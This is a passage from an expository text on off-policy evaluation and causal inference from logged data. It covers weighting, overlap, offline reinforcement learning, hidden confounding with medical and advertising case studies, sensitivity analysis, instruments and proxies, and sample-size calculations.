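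Clipping the weights helps when records are scarce. In the one-in-a-thousand program, the unclipped estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points. Capping the weights at 50 cuts that to 0.3 points, but the estimate then centres on 4.6% instead of the true 6.0%. The typical total error still falls from 3.9 points to 1.5, so clipping is worthwhile if the shop wants the closest single estimate. It is dangerous if the shop also wants a margin of error, because the 95% interval would run from about 4.0% to 5.2% and miss the true value. Clipping also doesn't help with actions that the logging policy never took, because they have no records to weight.

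Another approach, which matters most for systems that choose among thousands of films, songs or products, assumes that similar actions have similar effects. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, describe each action by an *embedding*, a set of features such as a film's genre and price, and compute the weights from the features instead of the actions. Suppose a shop has recommended 1,000 products uniformly at random, and the target policy always recommends one detective novel. The ordinary weight on each record of that novel is 1,000. If the products fall into 20 equal categories and only the category affects sales, the shop can use every record from the novel's category, with a weight of 20. It could even evaluate a novel that it had never recommended.

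The estimate is biased whenever the novel sells better or worse than the rest of its category. Narrower categories reduce the bias but bring back the large weights. Good features are also hard to define by hand, so *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the inner layers of a model trained to predict the reward. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, these learned features worked better than features people had defined in advance.

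An outcome model can also fill the gap by extrapolating. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, because it relies only on the model's prediction where the log has no records. If the shop's model assumed that a discount changes everyone's purchase rate equally, it would estimate that change as −1 point from the returning customers. It would then predict a rate of 1% for new customers with a discount and a value of 5.0% for discounting everyone. The true figures are 3% and 6.0%, but no record in the log would reveal the error.

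*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) replaces the single prediction with a range. It assumes only a limit on how fast the average outcome can change between recorded and unrecorded situations. If the shop assumes that new customers' purchase rate with a discount is within ten points of returning customers', the new customers' rate lies between 0% and 19%, and the value of discounting everyone lies between 4.5% and 14.0%. The analyst can vary the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it, but can't tell from the log which limit is right. The range may also be too wide to settle a decision.

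*Pessimism* assigns the worst possible outcome to any action the log doesn't cover, so a learner has no reason to choose it. This is partly reasonable because companies tend to avoid actions they expect to go badly. But a pessimistic learner will also pass over a good action that nobody has tried. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a softer version that limits the share of a policy's choices that can fall outside the log. They enforce the limit through the average weight, so the method needs no outcome model.

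The researchers compared these remedies on logs they simulated from labelled photographs and credit-card fraud data, removing more and more actions from the logging policy. Plain weighting got worse as the number of missing actions grew. Forbidding all unrecorded actions also did poorly, probably because the best action was often among them. The doubly robust method and the limit on unrecorded choices did well on both datasets. When the researchers gave the outcome model fewer input features, the methods that relied on it got worse, but the limit was unaffected. The limit is therefore a sensible default if nobody trusts the outcome model, although they tested it only on simulated logs.

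### Why offline reinforcement learning overrates the unknown

Gaps in the log do more damage when one decision follows another. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed log of such sequences, without letting it act. Many of its methods estimate a value Q(x, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation x and choosing well afterwards. The basic update adds the recorded reward r to the highest value available in the next situation x′:

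$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow r+\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$$

The maximum runs over all the actions in x′, including those that nobody took there. A fitted model guesses the values of these actions, and the maximum tends to pick a guess that is too high, just as a search over policies tends to pick a policy whose estimate is too high. With twenty equally good unrecorded actions and independent errors of typically one point, the highest guess will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The update copies this error into the value of the previous step, where another maximum adds its own, so after ten such steps the total could be about 19 points too high. An agent learning live would try the overrated action, get a worse result than predicted and lower the value, but an offline agent can't try it. Sachdeva and colleagues note that such learning can diverge, and that most methods therefore extrapolate very cautiously.

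*Conservative Q-learning* is a common way to do this. It adds a penalty to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours and raises the values of actions in the log. With a simple table of values, minimizing this objective gives

$$\hat Q(x,a)=T(x,a)-c\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\right)$$

T(x, a) is the value ordinary training would have produced, and c is the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the importance weight, so the deduction is zero for a policy that matches the logged policy. The deduction grows without limit as the propensity approaches zero.

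In the original shop, if c is half a percentage point, a weight of 5 lowers the estimated value of discounting only new customers by two points, from 6.5% to 4.5%. The estimate for the current policy stays at 5.7%, so the learner would keep it even though the other policy is better. If c is a tenth of a point, the better policy's estimate is 6.1%, and the learner would choose it. The log can't show which value of c is right.

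The theory of offline reinforcement learning makes precise how much coverage a learner needs, and a short argument gives the main idea. Suppose the estimated value V̂(π) of each policy is within a margin b(π) of its true value, where b(π) is large for policies that the log covers badly. A pessimistic learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − b(π), much as counterfactual risk minimization does. Then for any other policy π,

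$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-b(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-b(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-2\,b(\pi)$$

The learned policy is therefore at most 2b(π) worse than π, however badly the log covers other policies, so the log only needs to cover one good policy. For a learner that simply picks the policy with the highest estimate, a similar guarantee would require the log to cover every policy under consideration, because the learner may pick the worst-covered one. In sequential problems, coverage means that the log must include the situations a policy would lead to, as well as its actions in them.

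Sachdeva and colleagues object that nobody can check whether a log covers the best policy, because nobody knows which policy is best. The guarantee is still useful because it applies to every policy the log covers, even if the best one isn't among them. No method can do much better, because two worlds that differ only in what an unrecorded action would achieve produce identical logs, and a learner can't tell which one it is in.

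### Richer records and free text

Analysts usually want to record as much as possible about each situation, so that no confounder stays hidden. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes how this reduces overlap, because the action becomes more predictable as the record includes more detail. For example, a patient's scans, test results and doctor's notes may make the doctor's choice of drug almost completely predictable, and few similar patients will have received the other one.

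D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of characteristics grows. Suppose half the people are in each group, every propensity is between 10% and 90%, and the characteristics are independent. With 100 characteristics, the average gap between the two groups' means can be at most 0.27 standard deviations. With 10,000, it can be at most 0.027, so the groups would have to be nearly identical on most of them. Trimming can also remove most of the data. If someone could guess from the record which action was taken with 99% accuracy, at most a tenth of the cases could have propensities in that range, and the analyst would have to discard the rest.

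Known randomization avoids the problem. The shop's program uses only whether a customer is new, so the propensity stays at 80% or 20% however many other facts the shop records.

With free text, the set of possible actions is vast as well as the context being rich. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies that are 100 pieces long, so almost every possible reply is missing from any log. Even when a reply is in the log, its weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios of all its pieces. If the new model makes each of 100 pieces just 10% more likely than the old one did, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

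*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) nevertheless describes improving a translation system from a log that contained only the system's most probable translation of each sentence. The researchers scored each logged translation with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They trained on those scores without showing the learner the human translations. On German-to-English translations of TED talks, the system's score rose from 22.8 to 24.8, while a system tuned on the human translations reached 25.6. Logging randomly sampled translations instead gave almost the same gain.

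Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of sentences took the place of random choice, because the same phrase appears in different sentences with different translations. This relies on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects, applied here to phrases. The task was also easier because the feedback was simulated, which made it cleaner than real users' ratings, and because the translation system had only 12 adjustable weights. Modern language models have billions, so they have far more ways to drift towards text that the log has no information about.

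### Systems that always make the same choice

Many other systems are also deterministic and always take the action with the highest score. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, and weighting can only evaluate the policy that is already running. If the company updated its system occasionally, the analyst can treat the sequence of versions as one randomized policy, but this fails if customers changed over the same period.

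Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, instead use the cases near the system's cut-off. If a system gives coupons to everyone with a score above 50, customers with 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly alike, but only one of them gets a coupon. The method has three steps:

1. For each customer, the analyst makes small random changes to the recorded features, runs the old system on each altered version and notes how often it gives a coupon. This share is the *approximate propensity score*.
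2. The analyst keeps only customers whose share is strictly between 0 and 1. Among them, a regression that adjusts for the share estimates the coupon's effect, β̂.
3. For a new policy π, the estimated value is the average recorded outcome plus β̂ times the change in the share of customers who get a coupon.

The last step assumes that a coupon has the same effect on everyone. Without that assumption, β̂ describes only customers near the cut-off.

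Narita and colleagues applied the method at Mercari, an online marketplace where people sell to one another. Mercari had offered coupons worth about $8 to customers who had signed up four days earlier and had not yet bought anything. A model predicted how much a coupon would increase each customer's purchases, and the 80% with the highest predictions got one. In the raw data on 89,486 customers, those selected for a coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Using customers near the cut-off, the researchers instead estimated that selection raised spending by between 35% and 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band they used.

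Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so a coupon pays off if it brings in more than ten dollars of purchases for each dollar of points that customers redeem. The estimates ranged from 80 to 134 dollars. In the narrowest band, the standard error was 130, so that estimate is too imprecise to show that coupons pay off. In the widest band, the estimate was 92 with a standard error of 28, which is clearly above ten, but that band also includes customers further from the cut-off. Mercari's own system is built on the assumption that coupons work better on some customers than on others, which contradicts the assumption that they affect all customers equally. The evidence therefore supports offering coupons to somewhat more customers, but not to everyone.

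### Randomizing on purpose

A company that controls its system can create overlap by randomizing some decisions. Choosing uniformly at random would cover every action, but Khan and colleagues point out that this can be unethical or too expensive when some actions are harmful. The company would rather randomize only where the log is weakest.

Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, calculate where that is. Suppose a fraction α of the combined log will come from a new logging policy π_aug. For each situation x, they choose the π_aug that minimizes

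$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\,m(x,a)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{aug}}(a\mid x)}$$

Here m(x, a) is the average squared outcome, which for purchases is the purchase rate. The denominator is the propensity in the combined log. A term is large when the target policy favours an action that the combined log rarely contains, so the new records go to those actions first. To compare several target policies, the company replaces π(a | x) with the highest probability that any of them gives the action. The estimates remain unbiased even if the company guesses m badly, because every action that the target policy takes has a nonzero probability in the combined log.

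Suppose the shop that never gave new customers a discount wants to compare discounting everyone with discounting no one, and can experiment on 1,000 more new customers. The shop already has 5,000 records of new customers who got no discount, so if it treats m as constant, the method gives all 1,000 a discount. If 30 of them buy something, the estimate for discounting everyone narrows from between 4.5% and 54.5% to about 6.0%, give or take 0.7 points.

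Tucker and Joachims tested the method on Yahoo's randomized news log. They drew 900 records from an artificial logging policy and added 100 more. Over a wide range of policies, choosing the 100 by their method gave less variable estimates than drawing them from the target policy or uniformly at random. The method assumes that old and new records come from the same conditions, which is reasonable for clicks on news articles collected over a short period, but less so if the outcome takes a year and the market changes meanwhile.

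### Can records yield a policy far better than the one that made them?

Tucker and Joachims call methods that use only existing logs fundamentally limited, and a calculation supports this. The value of the target policy is the average of the weighted outcomes, so if outcomes are never negative and no importance weight exceeds M, that value is at most M times the value of the logging policy. For example, a policy that never makes any action more than 1.25 times as likely as the logging policy does can raise the shop's 5.7% to at most 7.1%. A policy that departs further could do much better, but the logs contain less evidence about it, so a cautious learner will avoid it.

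A learner may still be able to combine good parts of different records. Suppose a software company assigns new customers at random to two teams. Team A helps every customer set up the product but never offers a discount at renewal. Team B never helps with setup but always offers the discount. With help, 80% of customers become active users, and without it 20% do. Among active users, 50% renew without a discount and 90% with one. Only 10% of inactive customers renew, with or without a discount. Team A's renewal rate is then 42%, team B's is 26%, and the company's average is 34%. Helping every customer and then offering the discount would give a renewal rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, more than double the average, although no customer in the log received both.

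This calculation also assumes that active users are alike however they became active. Team B's active users got there without help and may be keener than the ones who needed it. If only 60% of the active users whom team A had helped would renew with a discount, the combined policy would be worth 50%, and the log would look the same. Adding "received help" to each customer's description would remove the need for this assumption, but it would also remove the overlap, because no customer who received help was ever offered a discount.

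So the claim is too strong as a general rule. The combined policy does better than both teams even on the less favourable assumption, and the company could discover it because its two teams worked differently. If team A had served every customer, the log would contain no discounts, and the company could not estimate their effect.

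## What if the actions were chosen for reasons the record leaves out?

Estimates from a log can be wrong even if it contains many examples of every action. The methods described so far assume that, among cases that look the same in the record, the choice of action was unrelated to how each action would have turned out. This assumption, called *unconfoundedness*, fails when whoever chose the actions used relevant information that wasn't recorded.

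### Sicker patients and stronger drugs

Suppose the doctors in the earlier case, who give stronger drugs to sicker patients, are choosing between a standard drug and a strong one for a lung infection. Epidemiologists draw such situations as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the drug to recovery and represents the effect the hospital wants to measure. Two more run from the confounder, the severity of the illness, to the drug and to recovery. The drug and recovery are therefore connected both directly and through severity. An analyst can remove the connection through severity by comparing patients who were equally ill, but only if the record includes severity.

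In this invented example, 1,000 patients have identical files, but the doctors could see who was severely ill:

| Illness | Drug | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Strong | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe | Standard | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild | Strong | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild | Standard | 400 | 320 | 80% |

The strong drug raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups. But the hospital's file shows only that 58% of patients on the strong drug recovered, compared with 72% on the standard one.

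Weighting doesn't help. According to the file, every patient had a 50% chance of the strong drug, so each patient who got it counts as two, and the estimate for giving it to everyone is still 58%. The true figure is 70%. Any weight that an analyst calculates from the file will be the same for two patients whose files match and who took the same drug. Four in five of the patients on the strong drug are severely ill, and they still make up four fifths of the weighted group, although only half of all patients are severely ill. In symbols, with u for the hidden factor, the average outcome in the log is

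$$E[Y\mid x,a]=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,u,a)$$

The fraction is the distortion, and it equals 1 if the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. Here it is 1.6 for severe patients and 0.4 for mild ones. The correct weights are 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, but nobody can calculate them without knowing who was severely ill. An outcome model trained on the same 500 patients also predicts 58%, so the doubly robust estimator fails too. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that in a sequence of decisions, the same distortion affects the estimate at every step. The hidden factor may also change over time.

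You can't detect the problem from the file either, because its records would be the same if all the patients were equally ill and the strong drug really did lower the recovery rate from 72% to 58%.

Medicine has made this mistake on a large scale, as *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts. Observational studies, in which patients and doctors choose the treatment themselves, suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects women from heart disease after menopause, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. Women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease in the observational study, but researchers had to stop the therapy early in the trial because it was dangerously raising the rate of heart disease.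 Prescriptions then fell by 80%.

### Can a very detailed record solve the problem?

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tests whether a record with enough facts about each person captures everything important. It uses Facebook advertising, where the record is unusually detailed and randomized experiments show the right answer to compare against.

The study used 663 pairs of test and control groups from 563 experiments that advertisers ran in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.4 million users. Facebook assigned users at random to a test group, who could see the ad, or a control group, who could not. When the ad won the auction for a space on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, which is what that user would have seen without the campaign.

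In the median experiment, only 77% of the test group saw the ad. To find the effect on those who did, Gordon and colleagues essentially divided the difference between the groups by the share of the test group that saw the ad. For example, if 2.08% of the test group and 2.00% of the control group buy something, and 80% of the test group saw the ad, then the ad raised the purchase rate of the users who saw it by 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 percentage points. The *lift* is this increase as a percentage of the rate at which the same users would have bought without the ad.

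The researchers then pretended that the control groups didn't exist. They compared test-group users who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do, and adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user. These included age, activity on Facebook, interests, purchases in the previous month and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They tried two methods, each with neural networks as the underlying models:

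- *Stratified propensity score matching* estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares those who did and didn't see it within each band.
- *Double machine learning* combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys, much as the doubly robust estimator does, and applies both models only to users they were not fitted on.

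Advertisers measure several steps on the way to a sale, which together they call the purchase funnel. The table gives the median lift for each step, over 1,673 outcomes in all.

| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (such as viewing a page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle (such as adding to a basket) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower (such as a purchase) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

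An advertiser who needs a lift of 10% to break even should stop a campaign with a true lift of 5%, but would continue it on an estimate of 24%. For three quarters of the outcomes, the result from double machine learning differed from the experiment by more than chance could explain. With the 5,000 facts, it came closer than the raw comparison of users who saw the ad with users who didn't in about four cases out of five, but most of the error remained. With millions of users per campaign, the errors weren't due to a lack of data. The true effects are also small, and the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao found that even slight targeting can create a bias larger than the effect itself.

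Gordon and colleagues think the fault is in the data, not the models. Each time a user opens Facebook, an auction selects the ad based on the advertisers' bids, the ads' quality and the system's latest prediction of what this user will do. To reconstruct who saw an ad, an analyst would need to know for every auction whether the ad took part, won and appeared on the screen. Facebook doesn't keep those details, and storing them for what are probably billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. Many of the 5,000 facts date from the Sunday before the campaign began, so if a user started looking for a sofa two weeks later, that might affect the auction but the record would not show it. This explanation is a conjecture, but Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that gives it some support. For that paper, S. Tunuguntla bought advertising through his own bidding system, which logged every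 bid request, and his observational estimate did match an experiment.

Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at new customers than in campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when few people would have bought without the ad, since fewer purchases could then be wrongly credited to it. Having more users and a larger share of users who never saw the ad helped as well. But the average error stayed high even in these conditions. Moakler works for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the other two worked there part-time to get access to the data. An outside advertiser would have far less information and could hardly expect to do better.

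### Copying the design of a trial

The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. In *target trial emulation*, researchers take a randomized trial, real or hypothetical, and copy its design as closely as they can with existing patient records. This prevents some errors that aren't caused by hidden confounders. For example, suppose a study counts patients as treated from the day of diagnosis, though they started the drug months later. They had to survive those months to start the drug, so it appears to prolong life. A trial starts follow-up for everyone on the day of assignment, and an emulation has to do the same.

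*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the best-known test, RCT-DUPLICATE, in which a team emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, they looked in the claims for equivalents of its patients, treatments, outcome and time frame. They matched patients who had just started one drug to patients who had just started the other, using more than 100 characteristics, and checked that the groups were large and similar enough. They publicly registered the plan before looking at the results.

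In LEADER, a diabetes trial, patients on the new drug had heart attacks and similar events at 0.87 times the rate of the other patients. The raw claims data gave a ratio of 0.57, which makes the drug look far better than it is, and the matched analysis gave 0.82. Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.93 in the 16 trials whose design could be copied closely and 0.53 in the other 16. Some emulations were badly wrong. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, which favoured the new treatment, but the claims data gave 1.13, which favoured the alternative.

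Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, traced most of the disagreement between trials and their emulations to three differences. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where the claims don't record it. Some made patients stop a medicine they were already taking, which is not part of ordinary care. And some drugs work slowly, and many patients outside trials stop taking them too soon to benefit. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 29 trials, but it suggests that many failed emulations tested a slightly different question from the trial's.

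These results come from favourable conditions, since the team chose trials whose main confounders the claims data seemed to capture, and it divided them into close and less close copies after seeing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close copies. All the emulations in that review came after the trials had reported, and only about a third of the studies had a public protocol, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods towards a known answer. That was impossible in two RCT-DUPLICATE cases because the trials were still running. The emulations gave ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later gave 0.98 and 1.28. Two cases are too few to settle the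 matter, and the second trial's estimate was very imprecise.

Average agreement between observational studies and trials is also a weak guide to any single study. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pools 29 earlier reviews, found no significant average difference between the two. Yet in 17.6% of the comparisons, their results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

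Matching on 100 characteristics worked for drugs while 5,000 facts were not enough for advertising, probably because the choices were made differently. A doctor often picks between two similar drugs for reasons that have little to do with how the patient will fare, whereas Facebook's system picks users because it predicts they will respond.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden factor can still ask how much it could change the answer. *Sensitivity analysis* does this by assuming a limit on the factor's influence. In the version that Kallus and Zhou use, the limit applies to the odds of treatment, which are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Let e be the propensity that the analyst calculates from the record and e* the true one, which also depends on the hidden factor. The assumption is that for some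 number Γ (gamma), at least 1,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds. Since 1/e* = 1 + (1 − e*)/e*, this puts limits on the true weight:

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{e}-1\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{e^*}\;\le\;1+\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{e}-1\right)$$

With Γ = 2, a patient whose recorded propensity is 0.8 has a nominal weight of 1.25 and a true weight between 1.125 and 1.5. A patient with a recorded propensity of 0.2 has a nominal weight of 5 and a true weight between 3 and 9. So the uncertainty is greatest for rare actions, where the estimates were already weakest. The analyst then searches these ranges for the weights that make the policy look worst and best.

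In the two-drug example, every recorded propensity is 0.5, so with Γ = 2 each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The weights must still average 2, because half the patients have to represent everyone. The strong drug's recovery rate is 43.5% if the large weights go to patients who didn't recover, and 68.5% if they go to patients who did. For the standard drug, the range is 58% to 79%. The strong drug could therefore be anywhere from 35.5 points worse to 10.5 points better. The hospital's apparent finding that the strong drug is worse holds only if Γ is at most 1.5. The doctors' odds of prescribing the strong drug were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the real Γ is 4.

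With no limit on Γ, the effect could be anywhere between −57 and +43 points. Such ranges are typically useless for sequences of decisions too, according to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). The method therefore needs a believable value of Γ, which the log doesn't contain. A common approach, described in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), is to drop each recorded variable in turn, see how much the estimated odds change, and assume that the hidden factor is no stronger than, say, age or sex. This is a reasonable starting point, but in the drug example the doctors relied mainly on the unrecorded factor.

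Kallus and Zhou use these ranges to choose a policy. Their method compares each candidate with a baseline, such as current medical practice, and picks the one with the largest worst-case improvement. If no candidate improves on the baseline in the worst case, the method keeps the baseline. They prove that the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, provided that the real confounding is within Γ. In a test on partly simulated data from the hormone studies, they learned policies from the observational study and evaluated them on the trial. Ordinary policy learning harmed patients, while their method improved on the baseline. The method is cautious, like the pessimistic learners in the previous section, but more data will never remove the uncertainty that comes from confounding. It also can't discover that an effect is the reverse of what the record shows.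 For the lung infection, for example, it would keep the standard drug at any value of Γ.

### Instruments, proxies and small experiments

An *instrument* can help analysts estimate an action's effect even when the record leaves out the reasons for choosing it. An instrument is something that influences which action people take but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. One doctor gives the strong drug to 70% of patients and the other to 30%, and their patients' recovery rates are 67% and 63%. If the doctors are alike in every other way, only the extra prescriptions can explain the four-point gap in recovery. Dividing that gap by the 40-point difference in prescribing gives the correct effect of ten points.

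The random assignment in Facebook's experiments is also an instrument, and a very good one because Facebook controls it. Natural instruments are riskier. If the first doctor is also more attentive, the estimated effect of the drug will include the benefit of that attention, and no test on the log can rule this out. The estimate also applies only to patients whose drug depended on which doctor they saw. Gordon and colleagues suggest looking for instruments inside advertising systems, which leave an advertiser out of some auctions, partly at random, to make its budget last.

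*Proxies* are imperfect measurements of the hidden factor. Adjusting for one in the usual way removes only part of the bias, but *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui, 2020) gives conditions under which two kinds of proxy together can remove all of it. One proxy, Z, must have no effect on the outcome, and the other, W, must not be affected by the action or by Z. Both must be related to the hidden factor. In the drug example, Z could be the pain score patients report on arrival, and W could be a blood test from the same hour whose result came back after the doctor had chosen.

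The simplest case assumes straight-line relationships. If severity U lowers recovery and also shows up in the blood test, then, leaving out constants,

$$E[Y\mid a,z]=\beta a+\gamma\,E[U\mid a,z],\qquad E[W\mid a,z]=\delta\,E[U\mid a,z]$$

$$\Rightarrow\quad E[Y\mid a,z]=\beta a+\frac{\gamma}{\delta}\,E[W\mid a,z]$$

The unknown severity no longer appears in the equation. The analyst predicts the blood test result from the drug and the pain score, then regresses recovery on the drug and that prediction. The coefficient on the drug in this second regression is its true effect β.

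Finding good proxies takes some ingenuity. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) mentions a study that used ringworm as Z because it reflects how readily people seek medical care. Proxies must also be detailed enough. According to *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (2022), if all the variables are categorical, the proxies must have more categories than the hidden factor. For example, a pain score of "low" or "high" can't capture ten degrees of illness.

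A third option is to run a small experiment and use it to correct the large log. Suppose the log shows the strong drug lowering recovery by 14 points among patients under 70 and by 20 points among older ones. A small trial on the younger patients finds a gain of ten points, so the log is wrong by 24 points for them. If it is equally wrong for the older patients, who weren't in the trial, the drug's true effect on them is a gain of four points. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) develops a more flexible version and tests it on data from a large educational experiment. All such methods need some pattern that the log and the experiment share. If doctors judge older patients differently, the correction for younger patients won't fit them. Gordon and colleagues describe a similar plan for advertising, where a platform runs experiments on some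 campaigns and learns to predict the lift of the rest from simple measures such as clicks.

### An agent that logs its own choices

Hidden confounding comes from not knowing why someone chose an action. An AI agent can avoid this by recording all of its policy's inputs and choosing actions at random with recorded probabilities. Nothing outside the recorded input x can then influence the choice, so π₀(a | x, u) = π₀(a | x) for any hidden factor u, and Γ is 1 by construction. Kallus and Zhou make the same point about experiments, where unconfoundedness holds because researchers control the assignment.

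Suppose a sales agent picks one of two opening lines at random for each customer, and a recession then halves its sales. The recession affects customers who got either line and has no influence on which line the agent picks. A comparison of the two lines is therefore still unbiased, though noisier because there are fewer sales. The same applies to a cold that raises a user's heart rate or a rival shop that cuts its prices. These causes slow learning, perhaps impractically so, but their effects eventually average out with more data.

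The record must be complete, however. Facebook's choices were also automatic, but the analysts couldn't reconstruct them because the system hadn't kept its inputs. A language-model agent might read a customer's long complaint and offer a refund, while the log keeps only the first few lines. The rest of the complaint is a hidden confounder. The record must also include the agent's version. If a new version that offers more discounts goes live in December, and nobody logs the date or the version, the analysis will attribute Christmas sales to the discounts.

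Bias also returns when a person makes the final decision. If an agent drafts emails and a salesperson sends only those that seem right for the customer, the log of sent emails reflects the salesperson's judgement. The company can avoid this bias by comparing customers by what the agent drafted for them, whether or not it was sent, just as Facebook's experiments start from the groups users were assigned to. If the agent learns from the salesperson's own past emails, every problem in this section applies.

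Selective recording can bias a comparison even when the actions were chosen at random. Suppose an agent sends a pushy message to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and a polite one to another 1,000, but stores only the conversations in which the customer replies. The pushy message gets 100 replies and 50 sales, and the polite one gets 400 replies and 80 sales. In the stored conversations, the sales rate is 50% for the pushy message and 20% for the polite one, but among all recipients the rates are 5% and 8%.

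Missing outcomes cause similar bias if they are missing for reasons related to the result. In two of the three databases that RCT-DUPLICATE used, deaths outside hospital were recorded less completely, so a drug whose patients tended to die at home would look safer than it was. If 10% of yes-or-no outcomes are missing, the true rate could lie anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide, which is enough to hide most effects of an agent's choices.

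Finally, one person's treatment may change another person's outcome. Gordon and colleagues assume that this hardly happens with Facebook ads, though they note that nobody can test for it in general. It could easily happen when an agent handles something scarce. Suppose 200 patients want 100 appointments, and an agent reminds a random half of them to book. The reminded patients take 70 appointments and the others get 30, so reminders seem to raise the chance of an appointment from 30% to 70%. If the agent reminded everyone, half the patients would still go without, because there are only 100 appointments. Randomizing whole clinics instead of patients would reveal this, but it would leave far fewer units to compare.

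## How many outcomes are needed when results are rare and noisy?

An agent that records its own randomized choices avoids hidden confounding, but it may still need a very large number of outcomes to tell a better choice from a worse one. Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating that number.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose an agent sends message A to n randomly chosen customers and message B to n others, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ in both groups. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, analysts call a difference *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in only 5% of experiments if the two messages are equally good. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, δ. Estimates scatter around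 δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

$$\delta=2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=2\times 2.8^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). If 2% of customers buy something after message A and 2.1% buy after message B, a 5% relative improvement, then σ² is 0.0196 and the difference δ is 0.001. The rule gives about 314,000 customers per group. An agent that deals with 1,000 customers a day would need more than twenty months to fill both groups. For an event that happens to one person in a thousand, detecting a 10% relative improvement takes about 1.6 million people per group.

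When events are rare, the ability to detect an improvement depends mainly on the number of events. Each group needs about 16/r² events to detect a relative improvement of r, which is 1,600 for a 10% improvement and 6,400 for a 5% one. The rarer the event, the longer it takes to collect that many.

### What 25 advertising experiments could measure

Amounts of money are often noisier than yes-or-no outcomes because a few customers spend a great deal. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomized experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers.

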